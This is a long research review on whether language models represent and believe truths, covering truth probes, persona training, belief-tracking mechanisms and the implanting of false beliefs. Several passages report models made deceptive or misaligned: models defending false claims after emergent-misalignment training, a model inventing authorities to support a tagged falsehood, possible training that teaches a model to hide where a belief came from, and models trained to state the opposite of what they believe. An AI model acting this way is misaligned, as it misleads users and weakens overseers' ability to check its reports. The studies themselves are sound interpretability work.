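For persona fine-tuning, whether a protection gap appears depends on how it is measured. At layer 56, the raw gap is +0.93, but with a new probe and the calibrated scale it is −0.029. The gap is therefore not good evidence that fine-tuning made the model partly believe Darwin's errors.

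### What emergent misalignment changes

Emergent misalignment produced the largest lift, but +0.28 is the average for only the two most affected of 13 categories of claim. The average over all 13 is about 0.11. The lift was 0.16 for conspiracy theories, 0.03 for endorsements of violence and 0.01 for plain factual errors. Some claims, such as one that calls Hitler a visionary leader, mix fact with judgement, and a probe trained on statements about cities might not measure belief in them.

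The rates in the last two columns of the table cover all 13 categories. The misaligned model defended false claims at high rates in every category, even claims like "Paris is the capital city of Germany", which it represented as barely truer than before. A model can therefore defend a claim stubbornly without coming to represent it as much truer. But this model defended true statements only 35 per cent of the time, so it wasn't stubborn about everything.

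The amount of training doesn't seem to explain why misaligned models differ from role-playing ones. Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to play Ada Lovelace with the same settings and number of examples as their misaligned models. With 7,049 examples, Llama's lift was +0.17 for Lovelace's errors and +0.44 for the atrocity claims, and it defended only 3.3 per cent of her errors. They suggest that this fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview.

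That may be true of the medical training, but a model can become misaligned without coming to represent the false claims it was trained on as true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B on harmless false versions of 12 facts. They generated one training set by telling the model to assert the false version. Every copy trained on this set asserted it too, but the more strongly a probe still ranked the true version above the false one, the more often the copy gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions (r = 0.96). Another set described a world in which the false version was true. For 11 of the 12 facts, copies trained on that set were less misaligned than those trained on the first, and most of them represented the false version as true.

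The two studies don't contradict each other, because they probed different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the claims they had trained the model on, while the other study scored claims about atrocities, which are far removed from the medical advice used in training. A model might still represent the falsehoods it was trained on as false while its treatment of other subjects changes. Still, the result from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues makes it hard to regard emergent misalignment simply as the adoption of false beliefs.

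They also found that different ways of reading a model can give conflicting results. After the model was trained on very wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, a truth probe poorly distinguished such answers from correct ones, yet the model's multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the correct ones. Whether someone concluded that the model's beliefs had changed could therefore depend on which measure they used.

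The phenomenon may also be unstable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports repeated cycles in which further training made models misaligned and then aligned again. Its measures of internal change, which did not include truth probes, did not reliably track these changes in behaviour.

### Why Darwin differs from the chakra conversation

A model prompted to play Darwin still appeared to represent his errors as false. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, however, a long conversation about chakras reversed the truth direction for claims on that subject. The difference could have several causes.

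One difference between the studies is where they applied the probe. Lampinen and colleagues used the activation at a "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn, while the historical study used whole statements in the user's turn. Darwin isn't committed to whatever a user types, so a direction that tracked the current speaker's views might not respond to the model playing him there. However, Sturgeon and colleagues say placing the statements in the model's turn didn't significantly change their results, though the appendix they cite for this describes a different check and gives no scores for the model's turn. Von Klinski and colleagues also put their answers in the model's turn, and their new probe still separated true answers from answers given in character.

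This doesn't entirely rule out an effect of position. A bare "Yes" has no content without the question before it, and its activation may reflect whether it is the expected reply in that conversation. Lampinen and colleagues add that asking the question might change the role the model is playing.

The choice of model is a less likely explanation. The historical study used Llama and Qwen, and the chakra experiment used Gemma 3 27B, but von Klinski and colleagues also tested Gemma and got much the same result as for Llama.

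The difference between the two studies also doesn't seem to come from how they summarise their scores. If playing Darwin had produced a reversal like the one about chakras, his errors should have scored higher than the truths he would have denied, and those truths should have dropped below the ones he knew. The researchers tested for this drop after prompting, examples and persona fine-tuning and found no significant one, but they tested at layer 30, where the probe's reliability is doubtful.

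I find the choice of statements a more convincing explanation. The chakra questions were about claims the model had apparently been making for several turns, while a prompt that describes Darwin's manner and the limits of his knowledge doesn't mention the aether.

The biographical examples covered Darwin's life rather than his worldview, and the questions used for fine-tuning included "Who are you?" and "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?" His errors therefore resemble the general facts in the chakra experiment, which the conversation hadn't discussed and which kept their scores. Character training, which did teach a worldview, moved the errors further than persona fine-tuning when both were measured the same way.

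How the model comes to play the role probably matters too. The Darwin prompt names him and tells the model to stay in character, so it's fairly clear that this is a performance. Biographical examples can have the same effect without naming anyone. Benji Berczi, who helped develop the method of giving such examples, says models realise the user wants them to adopt a persona and try to infer which one, so he considers the result largely role play. The chakra conversation didn't announce a performance, though opposite day showed that announcing one doesn't always prevent a reversal.

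Training can also tie a false opinion to a particular role. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training that model on documents in which "Qwen3" believes a false claim. The trained model acted as though it believed the claim only when a prompt identified it as Qwen3. The test measured only behaviour, so the model may have represented the claim as false throughout.

A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers could have a model play Darwin for ten turns about either the aether or barnacles, with and without an announcement that it is a performance. They could then use a probe to score the claim about the aether as a statement in the user's turn, as a statement in Darwin's turn, and as a "Yes" to a question. If the score depends on the content of the conversation, it should rise in all three places after the turns about the aether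 and stay low after the turns about barnacles.

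## Do models mark content as believed, fictional or hypothetical?

A model might read "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". To answer questions about the cup, it must keep track of which colour goes with Anna's belief and which with reality. A probe can show that the activations contain this information, but not how the model uses it. In July 2026 Steele and colleagues released two preprints about the mechanism, one on belief and one on a wider range of contexts, including paintings and hypotheticals. They built on earlier studies of how models track the beliefs of characters in a story.

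### Noor's view and the narrator's

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B-Instruct stories whose main character might be mistaken. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each story ended with a claim, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." The researchers trained probes on the outputs of single attention heads to predict whether the claim was true and, separately, whether the main character would believe it. Probes on many heads accurately predicted whether the claim was true. Probes on most heads were useless for predicting the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate.

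They also pushed the activations of the best heads towards "true for Noor but false in the story". This raised Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33 to 66 per cent and lowered it on true beliefs from 95 to 85. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy rose from 47 to 74 per cent on false beliefs and fell from 73 to 63 on true ones. The share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37 to 38 per cent.

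Zhu and colleagues think the truth probe detects the model's own belief, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes the result as a distinction between self and other. Both interpretations go beyond the evidence, since attributing a view to a story's narrator is different from holding it. A better test would use a narrator the model has reason to doubt, such as one who says Paris is in Peru.

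*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the probes to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families. Larger models and fine-tuned ones represented characters' beliefs better, but irrelevant changes to the prompt could lower the probes' accuracy. The probes detected the narrator's view in the earliest layers, but characters' beliefs only in intermediate ones. The narrator's view may simply be easier to compute. In Noor's story, it depends only on which milk the coworker poured, whereas Noor's belief also depends on whether she was watching.

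### Looking up what Carla believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how larger models find the answer. Suppose that Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The process has three main steps:

1. As the model reads the story, it gives each character, object and drink an internal marker for "first" or "second". It copies the markers for Carla and the cup to the token for "coffee".
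2. The question mentions Carla and the cup again, so the model copies the same two markers to the last token. Attention matches the two sets of markers and brings back the drink's own marker, "second".
3. The model uses that marker to find the second drink, and answers "coffee".

The researchers call each search a lookback. To test this account, they took the last token's activation from another story, in which the right answer was the first drink, tea, and copied it into the original run. When they did this between layers 34 and 52 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. That was wrong for both stories, but it would be expected if the activation at those layers specified only that the answer was the first drink. From layer 56 onwards, the same operation produced "tea", so by then the activation held the drink itself. If the text says that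 Carla can see Bob, the model uses a further lookback to add what he did to what she knows.

So these models find the relevant part of the story when a question requires it, rather than storing Carla's beliefs separately in advance. The same kind of search could find who owns which cup, so the procedure isn't specific to belief. If a model also marks some content as believed and other content as real, researchers need a different experiment to find the mark.

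### Copying red into blue

Steele and colleagues looked for it with a method called Distributed Alignment Search, which can be illustrated with two texts that differ only in colour. After "Anna believes the cup is blue", the model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue", and after the other text it completes it with "red". Copying the entire activation at the answer from the red run into the blue one would copy everything else along with the colour, so the result would be uninformative. The researchers therefore copy only a small slice of the activation. If the answer changes to "red", the slice carries the colour.

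For a slice with a single direction r, of length 1, the calculation is

x_new = x_blue + [r·(x_red − x_blue)] r

For example, let the blue activation be (3, 5), the red one (7, 1) and r the direction (1, 0). The new activation is (7, 5), which takes its first number from the red run and its second from the blue one. Steele and colleagues used slices with eight directions for belief. A computer finds these directions by trying many swaps and adjusting the directions to make the red answer more probable, without changing the model. The researchers then test the slice on new texts and compare it with a random slice of the same size.

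A search like this can find a way to control a model that the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues guard against this by allowing only straight directions and testing whether a slice trained for one purpose also works for another.

Their first test of this kind compared beliefs stated in the text with beliefs the model has to infer from what a character saw. In models without instruction tuning, a slice trained on either type had 74 to 97 per cent as much effect on the other. The two types still arise differently. When the researchers changed which painter the character had seen, the inferred belief changed about 99 per cent of the time, while a stated belief hardly ever did. They suggest that a lookback supplies the inferred colour, which then ends up in the same slot as a stated one.

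### One slot, separate routers

To compare belief with reality, they used texts that gave both colours in varying order. A slice trained to change the model's answers about what Anna thinks changed its answers about the real colour nearly as much, and the reverse was also true. They call this slice the value slot. It worked about as well when the texts used materials instead of colours.

Something else must therefore determine which colour the model gives, and the researchers found it at the last token of the question, in the slices that act as routers. They took a slice from a text about another object in another colour, for example a bowl that Anna believes is green, and copied it into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. The model then answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, every time, which shows that the slice did not carry the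 colour green. A slice from a text about reality made the model switch from the believed colour to the cup's real colour, again without transferring the colour from the other text.

Steele and colleagues tested how strongly each kind of slice affected the question it wasn't trained on. The table shows this effect as a percentage of the slice's effect on the question it was trained on. For the routers, it shows the larger of the two results.

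| Slice | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value slot | 87% | 89% | 95% |
| Router | 1% | 0% | 16% |

Belief and reality share a slot but have separate routers. The best evidence that models use these routers comes from removing them during an ordinary run. Removing OLMo-2's belief router cut its accuracy on questions about belief from 96 per cent to 0, and removing its reality router cut its accuracy on questions about reality from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. Removing a random slice made almost no difference.

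In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, the colour word carries a label as well as the slot. A probe on that word could tell perfectly whether the colour came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. A study that used only probes might have concluded that the model relies on this label to separate the two. The swaps show that the part controlling the answer's colour works without the label, but the label may still have a use. A router that selects Anna's colour needs some way to tell it from the real one, just as a lookback needs a marker to match. Steele and colleagues think their router may be close to the part of a lookback that does the searching, but they haven't tested this.

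One of their checks failed in the Qwen models, where adding a belief router to a question that was already about belief partly disrupted the answer when it should have changed nothing. The texts also come from a few short templates, and the models without instruction tuning needed worked examples to answer reliably. The replication across three model families is reassuring, but nobody yet knows whether the mechanism works the same way in a novel or a long conversation.

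### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked whether models use a similar mechanism for other contexts. A typical text reads, "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other texts put the second colour in a dream, a film, someone's belief, a reported remark, the past or a hypothetical.

Linguists who study meaning with formal logic treat many of these contexts separately because each permits different inferences. Gilles Fauconnier instead proposed that one operation produces them all, in which a speaker opens a "mental space" and gives things new properties there. If a model worked this way, a slice trained on one context should work on the others. For example, the researchers trained a slice on hypotheticals such as "If things were different, the cup would be green" and applied it unchanged to texts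 about Alice's beliefs or about yesterday.

They summarised the results with a transfer index:

index = (c − f) / (w − f)

Here c is how often the swap changes the answer in a new context, w is how often it does so in the context it was trained on, and f is how often swapping a random slice does so. If c, w and f are 83, 100 and 37 per cent, the index is 0.46 / 0.63, or 0.73. Subtracting f matters because random slices with eight directions changed 28 to 38 per cent of answers.

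| Model | Swaps that worked in new contexts | Transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81–85% | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 92% | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 79–84% | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

The researchers set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism. All three averages reached this threshold, though Qwen and Falcon3 both had runs that fell below it. In every model, slices trained on paintings transferred less well than the others. A slice trained on the past also worked on the future, which was not one of the original contexts.

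Pythia has the highest index, but when a text gave several contexts and asked for the colour in one of them, it did no better than guessing, while Qwen2.5-3B answered most such questions correctly. So a high index doesn't show that a model can keep contexts apart. The paper on belief found reliable tracking of beliefs only in models with about 7 billion parameters or more. With worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B could infer a belief from what a character had seen, but it still couldn't reliably keep a belief separate from a conflicting reality. So most of the evidence for a router shared across contexts comes from models that are poor at one of the tasks the router is supposed to explain.

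The slices were trained to produce the colour from the other text, so a slice might transfer well because it carries a colour and not a context. The researchers ruled this out for paintings in three sizes of Qwen by using texts with different colours, as they had for belief. But they don't report the same check for transfer between contexts, where the check matters most.

One paper finds separate routers for belief and reality, and the other finds a router that many contexts share. Steele and colleagues reply that these findings are compatible because the contexts that share a router are ones other than reality, which is the model's default. This is consistent, but a shared router can't explain how a model chooses between Anna's belief about the cup and a painting of it when a text describes both. The model might use finer differences between contexts, since a probe trained to recognise one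 context transferred much better within a group, such as the past and yesterday, than between groups.

Contexts nested inside other contexts have their own routers. In tests on larger models, the router for "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" had no effect on questions about what she believes now, although her past and present beliefs shared a value slot. The same was true of a painting of a photograph and a painting that someone has a belief about. But models often treated "Alice might believe the cup is blue" as if it added no information, and answered with the colour she actually believed the cup to be.

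Philosophers usually treat belief as a special case because swapping two names for the same person can change whether a report of someone's belief is true. For example, Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can. In these models, belief was no more distant from hypotheticals than other contexts were. But the texts included no such name swaps, so they don't test this feature of belief.

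### Saying red and reasoning from blue

A belief should affect what someone infers as well as what she says. To test this, Steele and colleagues took texts with a single context and added a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. They trained one slice to change the colour the model reported and another to change who it said would get the object.

| Model | Slice trained on | Changed the reported colour | Changed who gets the object |
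|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reported colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Who gets it | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | Reported colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | Who gets it | 29% | 100% |

After the first kind of swap, Qwen would describe a blue cup as red but still give it to Anna. This separation was much less clean in Falcon3, and Pythia couldn't apply the rule at all.

In an ordinary run, both answers depend on the same word in the text, so they agree. This result therefore doesn't mean that models normally output one answer and reason from another. The search was also designed to find a slice that changed one particular answer, and such a slice would be easy to find in a model that stores the colour in more than one form.

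The result affects how researchers should test for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein require a model to use a belief-like representation when it works out what to write. A convincing test of this would check whether the representation affects an inference or an action as well as a report, because in Qwen a representation could change a report without influencing the simplest inference from the same fact.

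### Boxes, quotation marks and routers

The value slot fits Nichols and Stich's claim that pretence and belief share a single code. The same few directions represent "blue" whether it is Anna's opinion or the real colour, and a separate mechanism determines which colour the model gives. The two cases differ in how the model uses the content, as in their theory.

However, a shared slot isn't evidence of two boxes. A person who knows that the cup is red and that Anna thinks it is blue has both thoughts in her Belief Box, and she uses the same colour concepts in each. Any mind that builds complex thoughts from reusable parts would do the same, even without a Possible World Box.

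The shared router fits their theory less well, because it groups the contexts differently. Someone who trusts a text that says the cup was green yesterday believes that it was, and someone who trusts a text that says Alice thinks the cup is green believes that she thinks so. Both thoughts belong in the reader's Belief Box, and only a hypothetical, such as the cup's being green if things were different, belongs in the Possible World Box. Yet a slice trained on hypotheticals also largely controls the answers about yesterday and about Alice. The router seems to mark a colour as belonging somewhere other than the text's present reality, rather than as supposed.

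The label that the probe found at the colour word resembles the quotation marks that Leslie puts around a decoupled representation. But decoupled content should lose its normal effects, whereas the colour in the slot affects answers about belief and answers about reality almost equally.

Leslie's theory better explains nested contexts. He held that a decoupled representation is part of a larger one that specifies a person and an attitude, which fits the use of different routers for what Alice used to believe and what she believes now. The theory has more trouble explaining why belief shares a router with "yesterday", which involves no one's attitude. But Leslie designed it for pretence and might not have expected it to cover the past tense.

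Both theories are about the thinker's own attitudes, while these experiments test how a model handles contexts marked in the text. A test of the model's own attitudes could ask it to suppose something that contradicts what it learned in training. After "Suppose that Paris is in Peru", the model would have to complete both "On that assumption, Paris is in" and "In fact, Paris is in". "Peru" is in the text, but "France" would have to come from the model's parameters. If a router trained on hypothetical cups also switched the answer between Peru and France, it would be selecting between a supposition and something the model had learned.

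## Does training regulate a model's truth representations for truth?

A model's representation of truth can be regulated for truth in two senses. It is regulated in origin if training shaped it to track what is true, and regulated in operation if it now changes in response to evidence. Either can occur without the other. A smoke alarm with a dead battery was built to detect smoke but no longer does, while a device thrown together at random might detect smoke without having been built for that purpose. When Velleman says that natural selection or education designed our belief-forming systems to follow the truth, he is describing regulation in origin. Someone who drops a claim on seeing that it is false is an example of regulation in operation.

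### What predicting text rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict text. This training raises the probability of whatever word comes next, whether the text is an encyclopedia, a novel or a leaflet on astrology, so it rewards the model for predicting errors and fiction as well as facts.

Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Are language models rational?* that a model trained only to predict text generally has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. If a man falsely believes that he is head chef at a French restaurant, his belief is defective even if it gives him confidence in the kitchen, whereas he would make no mistake by merely imagining it. An internal state of a text predictor is defective only if it leads to bad predictions. A model might even predict its training text best by using a simplified, inaccurate picture of the world, and the inaccuracy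 would not make that picture defective.

One reply, based on Levinstein and Herrmann's comparison with evolution, is that tracking the truth can help a model predict text. For example, a model that accurately represents which chemicals react should be better at predicting laboratory reports. Hofweber and colleagues accept that accurate representations may help in this way, but deny that this makes truth the standard for the model's states. But if a state's standard of correctness comes from whatever process selected it, then human beliefs are correct when they help people have children, not when they are true. Anyone who thinks truth is the standard for human beliefs but only a means to prediction for models has to explain the difference.

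Their argument also doesn't rule out belief in every model. Developers usually then train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and if raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of the standard for the model's states. Rewards for brevity or elegance wouldn't have this effect. A model might also acquire the standard by perceiving the world through a camera, or by training on text selected for being true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models "might well have beliefs". They also raise a doubt about the ratings, since a rater can reward only what she takes to be true. If she is mistaken, training pushes the model towards her mistake, and the model tracks her approval instead of the truth.

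The case of selected text shows a problem with making belief depend on a model's origin. Hofweber and colleagues require that developers chose the training text because it is true, not just that it happens to be true. Two companies could therefore train on the same true text, only one of them having chosen it for its truth, and end up with models that have identical parameters. On this view, only one of the models might have beliefs, and no experiment on them could show which. Davidson's swampman raised the same problem for Velleman.

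### How a predictor could come to sort true from false

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offered an early explanation of truth directions. It proposed that a model groups sources that are usually right, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, into a "truthful persona". Once the model identifies a text as coming from this group, it can predict that the text will be accurate on other subjects too.

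Training Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, to answer questions from TruthfulQA correctly also made it more truthful on other, factually unrelated questions. Its rate of truthful answers to these rose from 39 to 74 per cent according to an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 per cent according to human judges. Training on ordinary trivia questions produced no such improvement. Alpaca seems to have learned to answer as a truthful speaker would, more than it learned new facts.

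In a second experiment, they trained small models on invented arithmetic. Each symbol had a right meaning and a wrong one, so that combining 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1, and each equation was labeled with its author's name. If an author had been right about other symbols, the models reliably predicted that the author would also be right about a symbol they had never seen that author use, but only if the data contained a group of authors who were right about nearly everything. When the authors were right about different symbols, nothing in the data connected the right answers with one another.

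A probe on these models could recover the right answer to an equation 93 per cent of the time when its author was usually wrong, and the wrong answer 79 per cent of the time when its author was the most accurate one. The models seem to have computed both answers and then selected one to suit the author. A mind that states an error without believing it would also need to retain the right answer, but this result doesn't show that the right answer is the one the model believes. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the persona depends on truth or on something superficial, such as a formal style.

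Style can't explain the truth direction in the very small model that Ravfogel and colleagues built. Each of its training texts had only four items, which were a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute (for example, France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British). With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that notices a mistake in the first pair should therefore stop expecting the second to be right. If there are very many possible attributes, knowing whether the text is a true one reduces the average prediction error for the last item by

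H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. That is a full bit if half the texts are true, 0.72 if 80 per cent are, and only 0.08 if 99 per cent are. Even at 99 per cent, the model learned to sort true from false. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but the sorting appeared only after about 7,500.

The model does this by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. To simplify, suppose that one number in its activation is always 1, and another is 0 if the two attributes match and either 2 or −2 if they don't. The point for a true text, (1, 0), lies halfway between the points for false ones, (1, 2) and (1, −2), so no single direction separates true from false. The model then rescales every activation to the same length, say 1. The true point stays where it is, and the false points move to about (0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89). The first number is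 now larger for true texts, which creates a truth direction. In the small model, the rescaling also makes the prediction of the second attribute more confident when the first was right.

"True" in this model means whatever attribute usually accompanied the subject in training. If most of the texts had called Churchill French, the direction would have marked "French" as true. So training regulated the direction for agreement with most of the text, which matches the truth only when most of the text is true. The model also memorised the fact before it learned the direction, so the memorised fact is the better candidate for a belief, and the direction marks whether a statement agrees with it.

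Larger models fit this account loosely. After two false sentences, Llama 3 8B gave a correct answer less than a quarter of the probability that it gave after true ones. A model that predicts text has to lower the probability somewhat, since an unreliable writer may well be wrong again, but a person who reads two false sentences about which languages people speak doesn't become less sure of a third fact that she already knows. Pushing Llama's activations towards "true" tended to raise the probability of the correct answer. In Pythia-6.9B, memorisation and the accuracy of a truth probe rose more gradually and largely together, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that rescaling produced the separation. They claim to have found only one way a truth direction could arise.

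Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is also weak. In 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled two events from the same article "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reports that a minister didn't resign, the resignation could be labelled "certainly false" even though the article contains no falsehood.

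### Training a model to overheat its cakes

A model's parameters stay the same during a conversation. To see how the model responds to evidence, researchers can either train it further or put the evidence into the conversation.

Stewart Slocum and colleagues tried both in *Believe It or Not*. They wanted Llama 3.3 70B to accept 24 false claims, one of which was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). For each claim, they trained a copy of the model on 40,000 invented documents, including textbooks and news articles, written as if the claim were true. They compared this training with a persuasive prompt and with editing the model's parameters directly.

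They tested whether the model would use the claim in other work, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents or given the prompt usually did, while edited models mostly did not. Then they challenged the claim by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and having another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, but models trained on the documents usually kept it unless it was absurd. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B, which in one case acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F.

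These tests measure how firmly a model holds a belief, not how well evidence controls that belief. A belief regulated for truth should change in response to good arguments but not bad ones. The opponent in the debate was right, so a model that never conceded might be more like a deluded person than a well-informed one. But the model had been trained on 40,000 documents supporting the claim, and a person who had read that many might reasonably trust them over a stranger.

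The effect of plausibility is more informative. The same method implanted a claim about a golfer's career more firmly than the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Someone who weighs new testimony against what she already knows would also resist the claim about gravity. But the model had presumably read far more about gravity than about the golfer, so we would expect the same result if it were merely being consistent with its training text. Earlier work that Slocum and colleagues cite suggests that when training texts conflict, models favour either the claim that appears more often or the one whose sources look trustworthy, which is closer to weighing evidence.

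As noted earlier, standard truth probes classed the implanted claims as true. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects they hadn't trained the model on. They fitted each probe to 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. These probes picked out most of the implanted false claims and missed only the most plausible ones, which concerned events after the model's training data ended or shortly before.

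One component of such a probe responded to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims similarly to suppositions. That would matter for the comparison with a belief box, but the invented documents also contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have learned to recognise their style.

### A claim held for as long as a tag contains it

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a single model accept any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on invented documents about up to 10,000 false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the tags. They then put new false claims in the tags and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the original model did this 9 per cent of the time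 and the trained model 86 per cent. In one case, the trained model invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated.

They also translated the model's intermediate activations into words. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when it processed a false claim in the tag. In the trained model, these words were about as rare for false claims as for true ones. But the trained model gave way to push-back more often than a model trained on documents about that one claim.

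By several of the usual signs, this model believed what the tag contained. But the tag controlled what it accepted, and Sutradhar and Roger had also trained it to answer as the original model would when the tag was empty. The model resembles a woman who sincerely asserts whatever is written on a card and stops when someone takes the card away. She responds to the card whether or not its claims are true. Her attitude comes and goes as a supposition does, although she doesn't admit to supposing anything.

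In a further stage of training, another model read each response and rewarded those that acted on the claim without citing the tag. Scores rose on some tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that rewarding a sign of belief makes that sign less reliable, because the model may have learned only to hide its source.

Cooney's work suggests that such hiding would be hard to detect. When he trained models to say the opposite of what they believed, a judge that read their written reasoning was still 82 per cent accurate, with honest and dishonest cases weighted equally. This was partly because he had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. In the tag experiment, the reward covered the written reasoning as well as the answer, so the reasoning would no longer provide independent evidence.

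### Opinions that move with the conversation

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests, had another model try to persuade them for ten rounds, and then asked again. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed under four kinds of persuasion.

| Persuasion | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
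|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | 72.7 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 37.8 |
| Social norms | 62.9 | 22.4 | 23.9 | 41.1 |
| Empathy | 65.7 | 29.3 | 24.4 | 38.3 |
| Support from high-status people | 64.4 | 15.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 |

If evidence were the main thing changing these models' positions, information should have worked much better than the support of important people. It did somewhat better with GPT-5 and Claude, made no difference with GPT-OSS and did slightly worse with DeepSeek. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an expert's support can be evidence, and people disagree about whether moral positions are true or false at all. Claude's figures are also low partly because it often refused the unsafe requests. The changes also affected what the models chose to do. After GPT-5 received relevant information, 43 per cent of the actions it chose reflected a different position from before.

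Reading had a smaller effect than persuasion. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27 per cent of political questions after reading long texts from one side, and the models' positions generally moved towards the politics of the texts they read. When the researchers hid up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, Grok's positions still shifted between 83 and 90 per cent of the time on the conservative texts they had chosen for this test.

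A reader who cared only about evidence would have less reason to change her mind about gun control if someone cut the passages on guns. Grok seems to have picked up a general outlook from the text, which looks like regulation for consistency with the text. However, Geng and colleagues found the relevant sentences by comparing their wording with the topic, so the cuts could have missed a general argument for limited government that bears on guns without mentioning them. They also measured only answers and actions. Like Gemma in the chakra conversation, these models may have said what fit the earlier text while representing something else as true.

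### An experiment with a footbridge

Some existing results help to separate text from approval. In the study by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, training a model on descriptions of a false world seems to have changed what it represented as true more than simply training it to assert the falsehoods did. If so, a truth representation depends on more than which answers training rewards. But a realistic description of a false world is misleading evidence as well as text, so the result doesn't separate text from truth.

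Researchers could separate all three with an obscure fact that the model hasn't encountered, such as the year a footbridge opened. Suppose they have confirmed it was 1934. They would train the model on a thousand web pages that give 1931, all citing the same blogger's guess, and on ten independent records that give 1934, such as council minutes and a dated photograph. Raters who wrongly believe the bridge opened in 1937 would then reward that answer.

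A probe trained on other subjects could then score all three dates. Because probes can fail after this kind of training, the researchers should also ask the model when the bridge's centenary inspection is due, using a prompt that doesn't mention the opening date. An answer of 2031 would suggest that the model relies on how often a claim appears, and an answer of 2037 would suggest that it has adopted the raters' opinion. If the model told people that the bridge opened in 1937 but planned the inspection for 2034, the raters' approval would have changed the date it states but not the date it uses for planning.

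A good predictor of text might also learn that bloggers say 1931 and councils say 1934 without having a view on which date is right. The researchers would therefore need to take readings while the model writes a blog post and a council report, as well as after a plain question. A belief should stay the same in all three, even if the date the model writes changes.

To test regulation while the model is running, researchers could challenge its date for the bridge in two conversations of equal length. In one, a user only insists that the model is wrong. In the other, she presents proof that the minutes and the photograph are of a different bridge and that the date in the other records was copied from them. If evidence controls the model's representation, its confidence in 1934 should fall much further in the second conversation, even if her proof is forged and 1934 is correct.

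## Does a partial separation vindicate or undermine folk psychology?

Language models keep what they represent as true separate from a role or conversation in some cases but not others. When a prompt told Llama to play Darwin, the model still seemed to represent his errors as false, but a long conversation about chakras reversed what Gemma represented as true on that subject. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses "inflationists" for people who think at least some everyday talk of a model's beliefs is warranted, and "deflationists" for people who think none of it is. Both can cite this partial separation as support, and which side it favours depends on what having a belief requires.

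### Representation and the disposition to act

The best case for beliefs in models begins with evidence that models represent the world. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. An internal state must carry information about the world and affect what the system does. The system's reasoning should follow familiar patterns, and the relations among its states should mirror the relations among the things they represent. A selection process should also have produced those states. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models meet all five conditions.

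Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers changed the model's representation of a square, its predicted next moves changed to match the altered board. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the model did just as well on games starting with one that the researchers had left out of its training.

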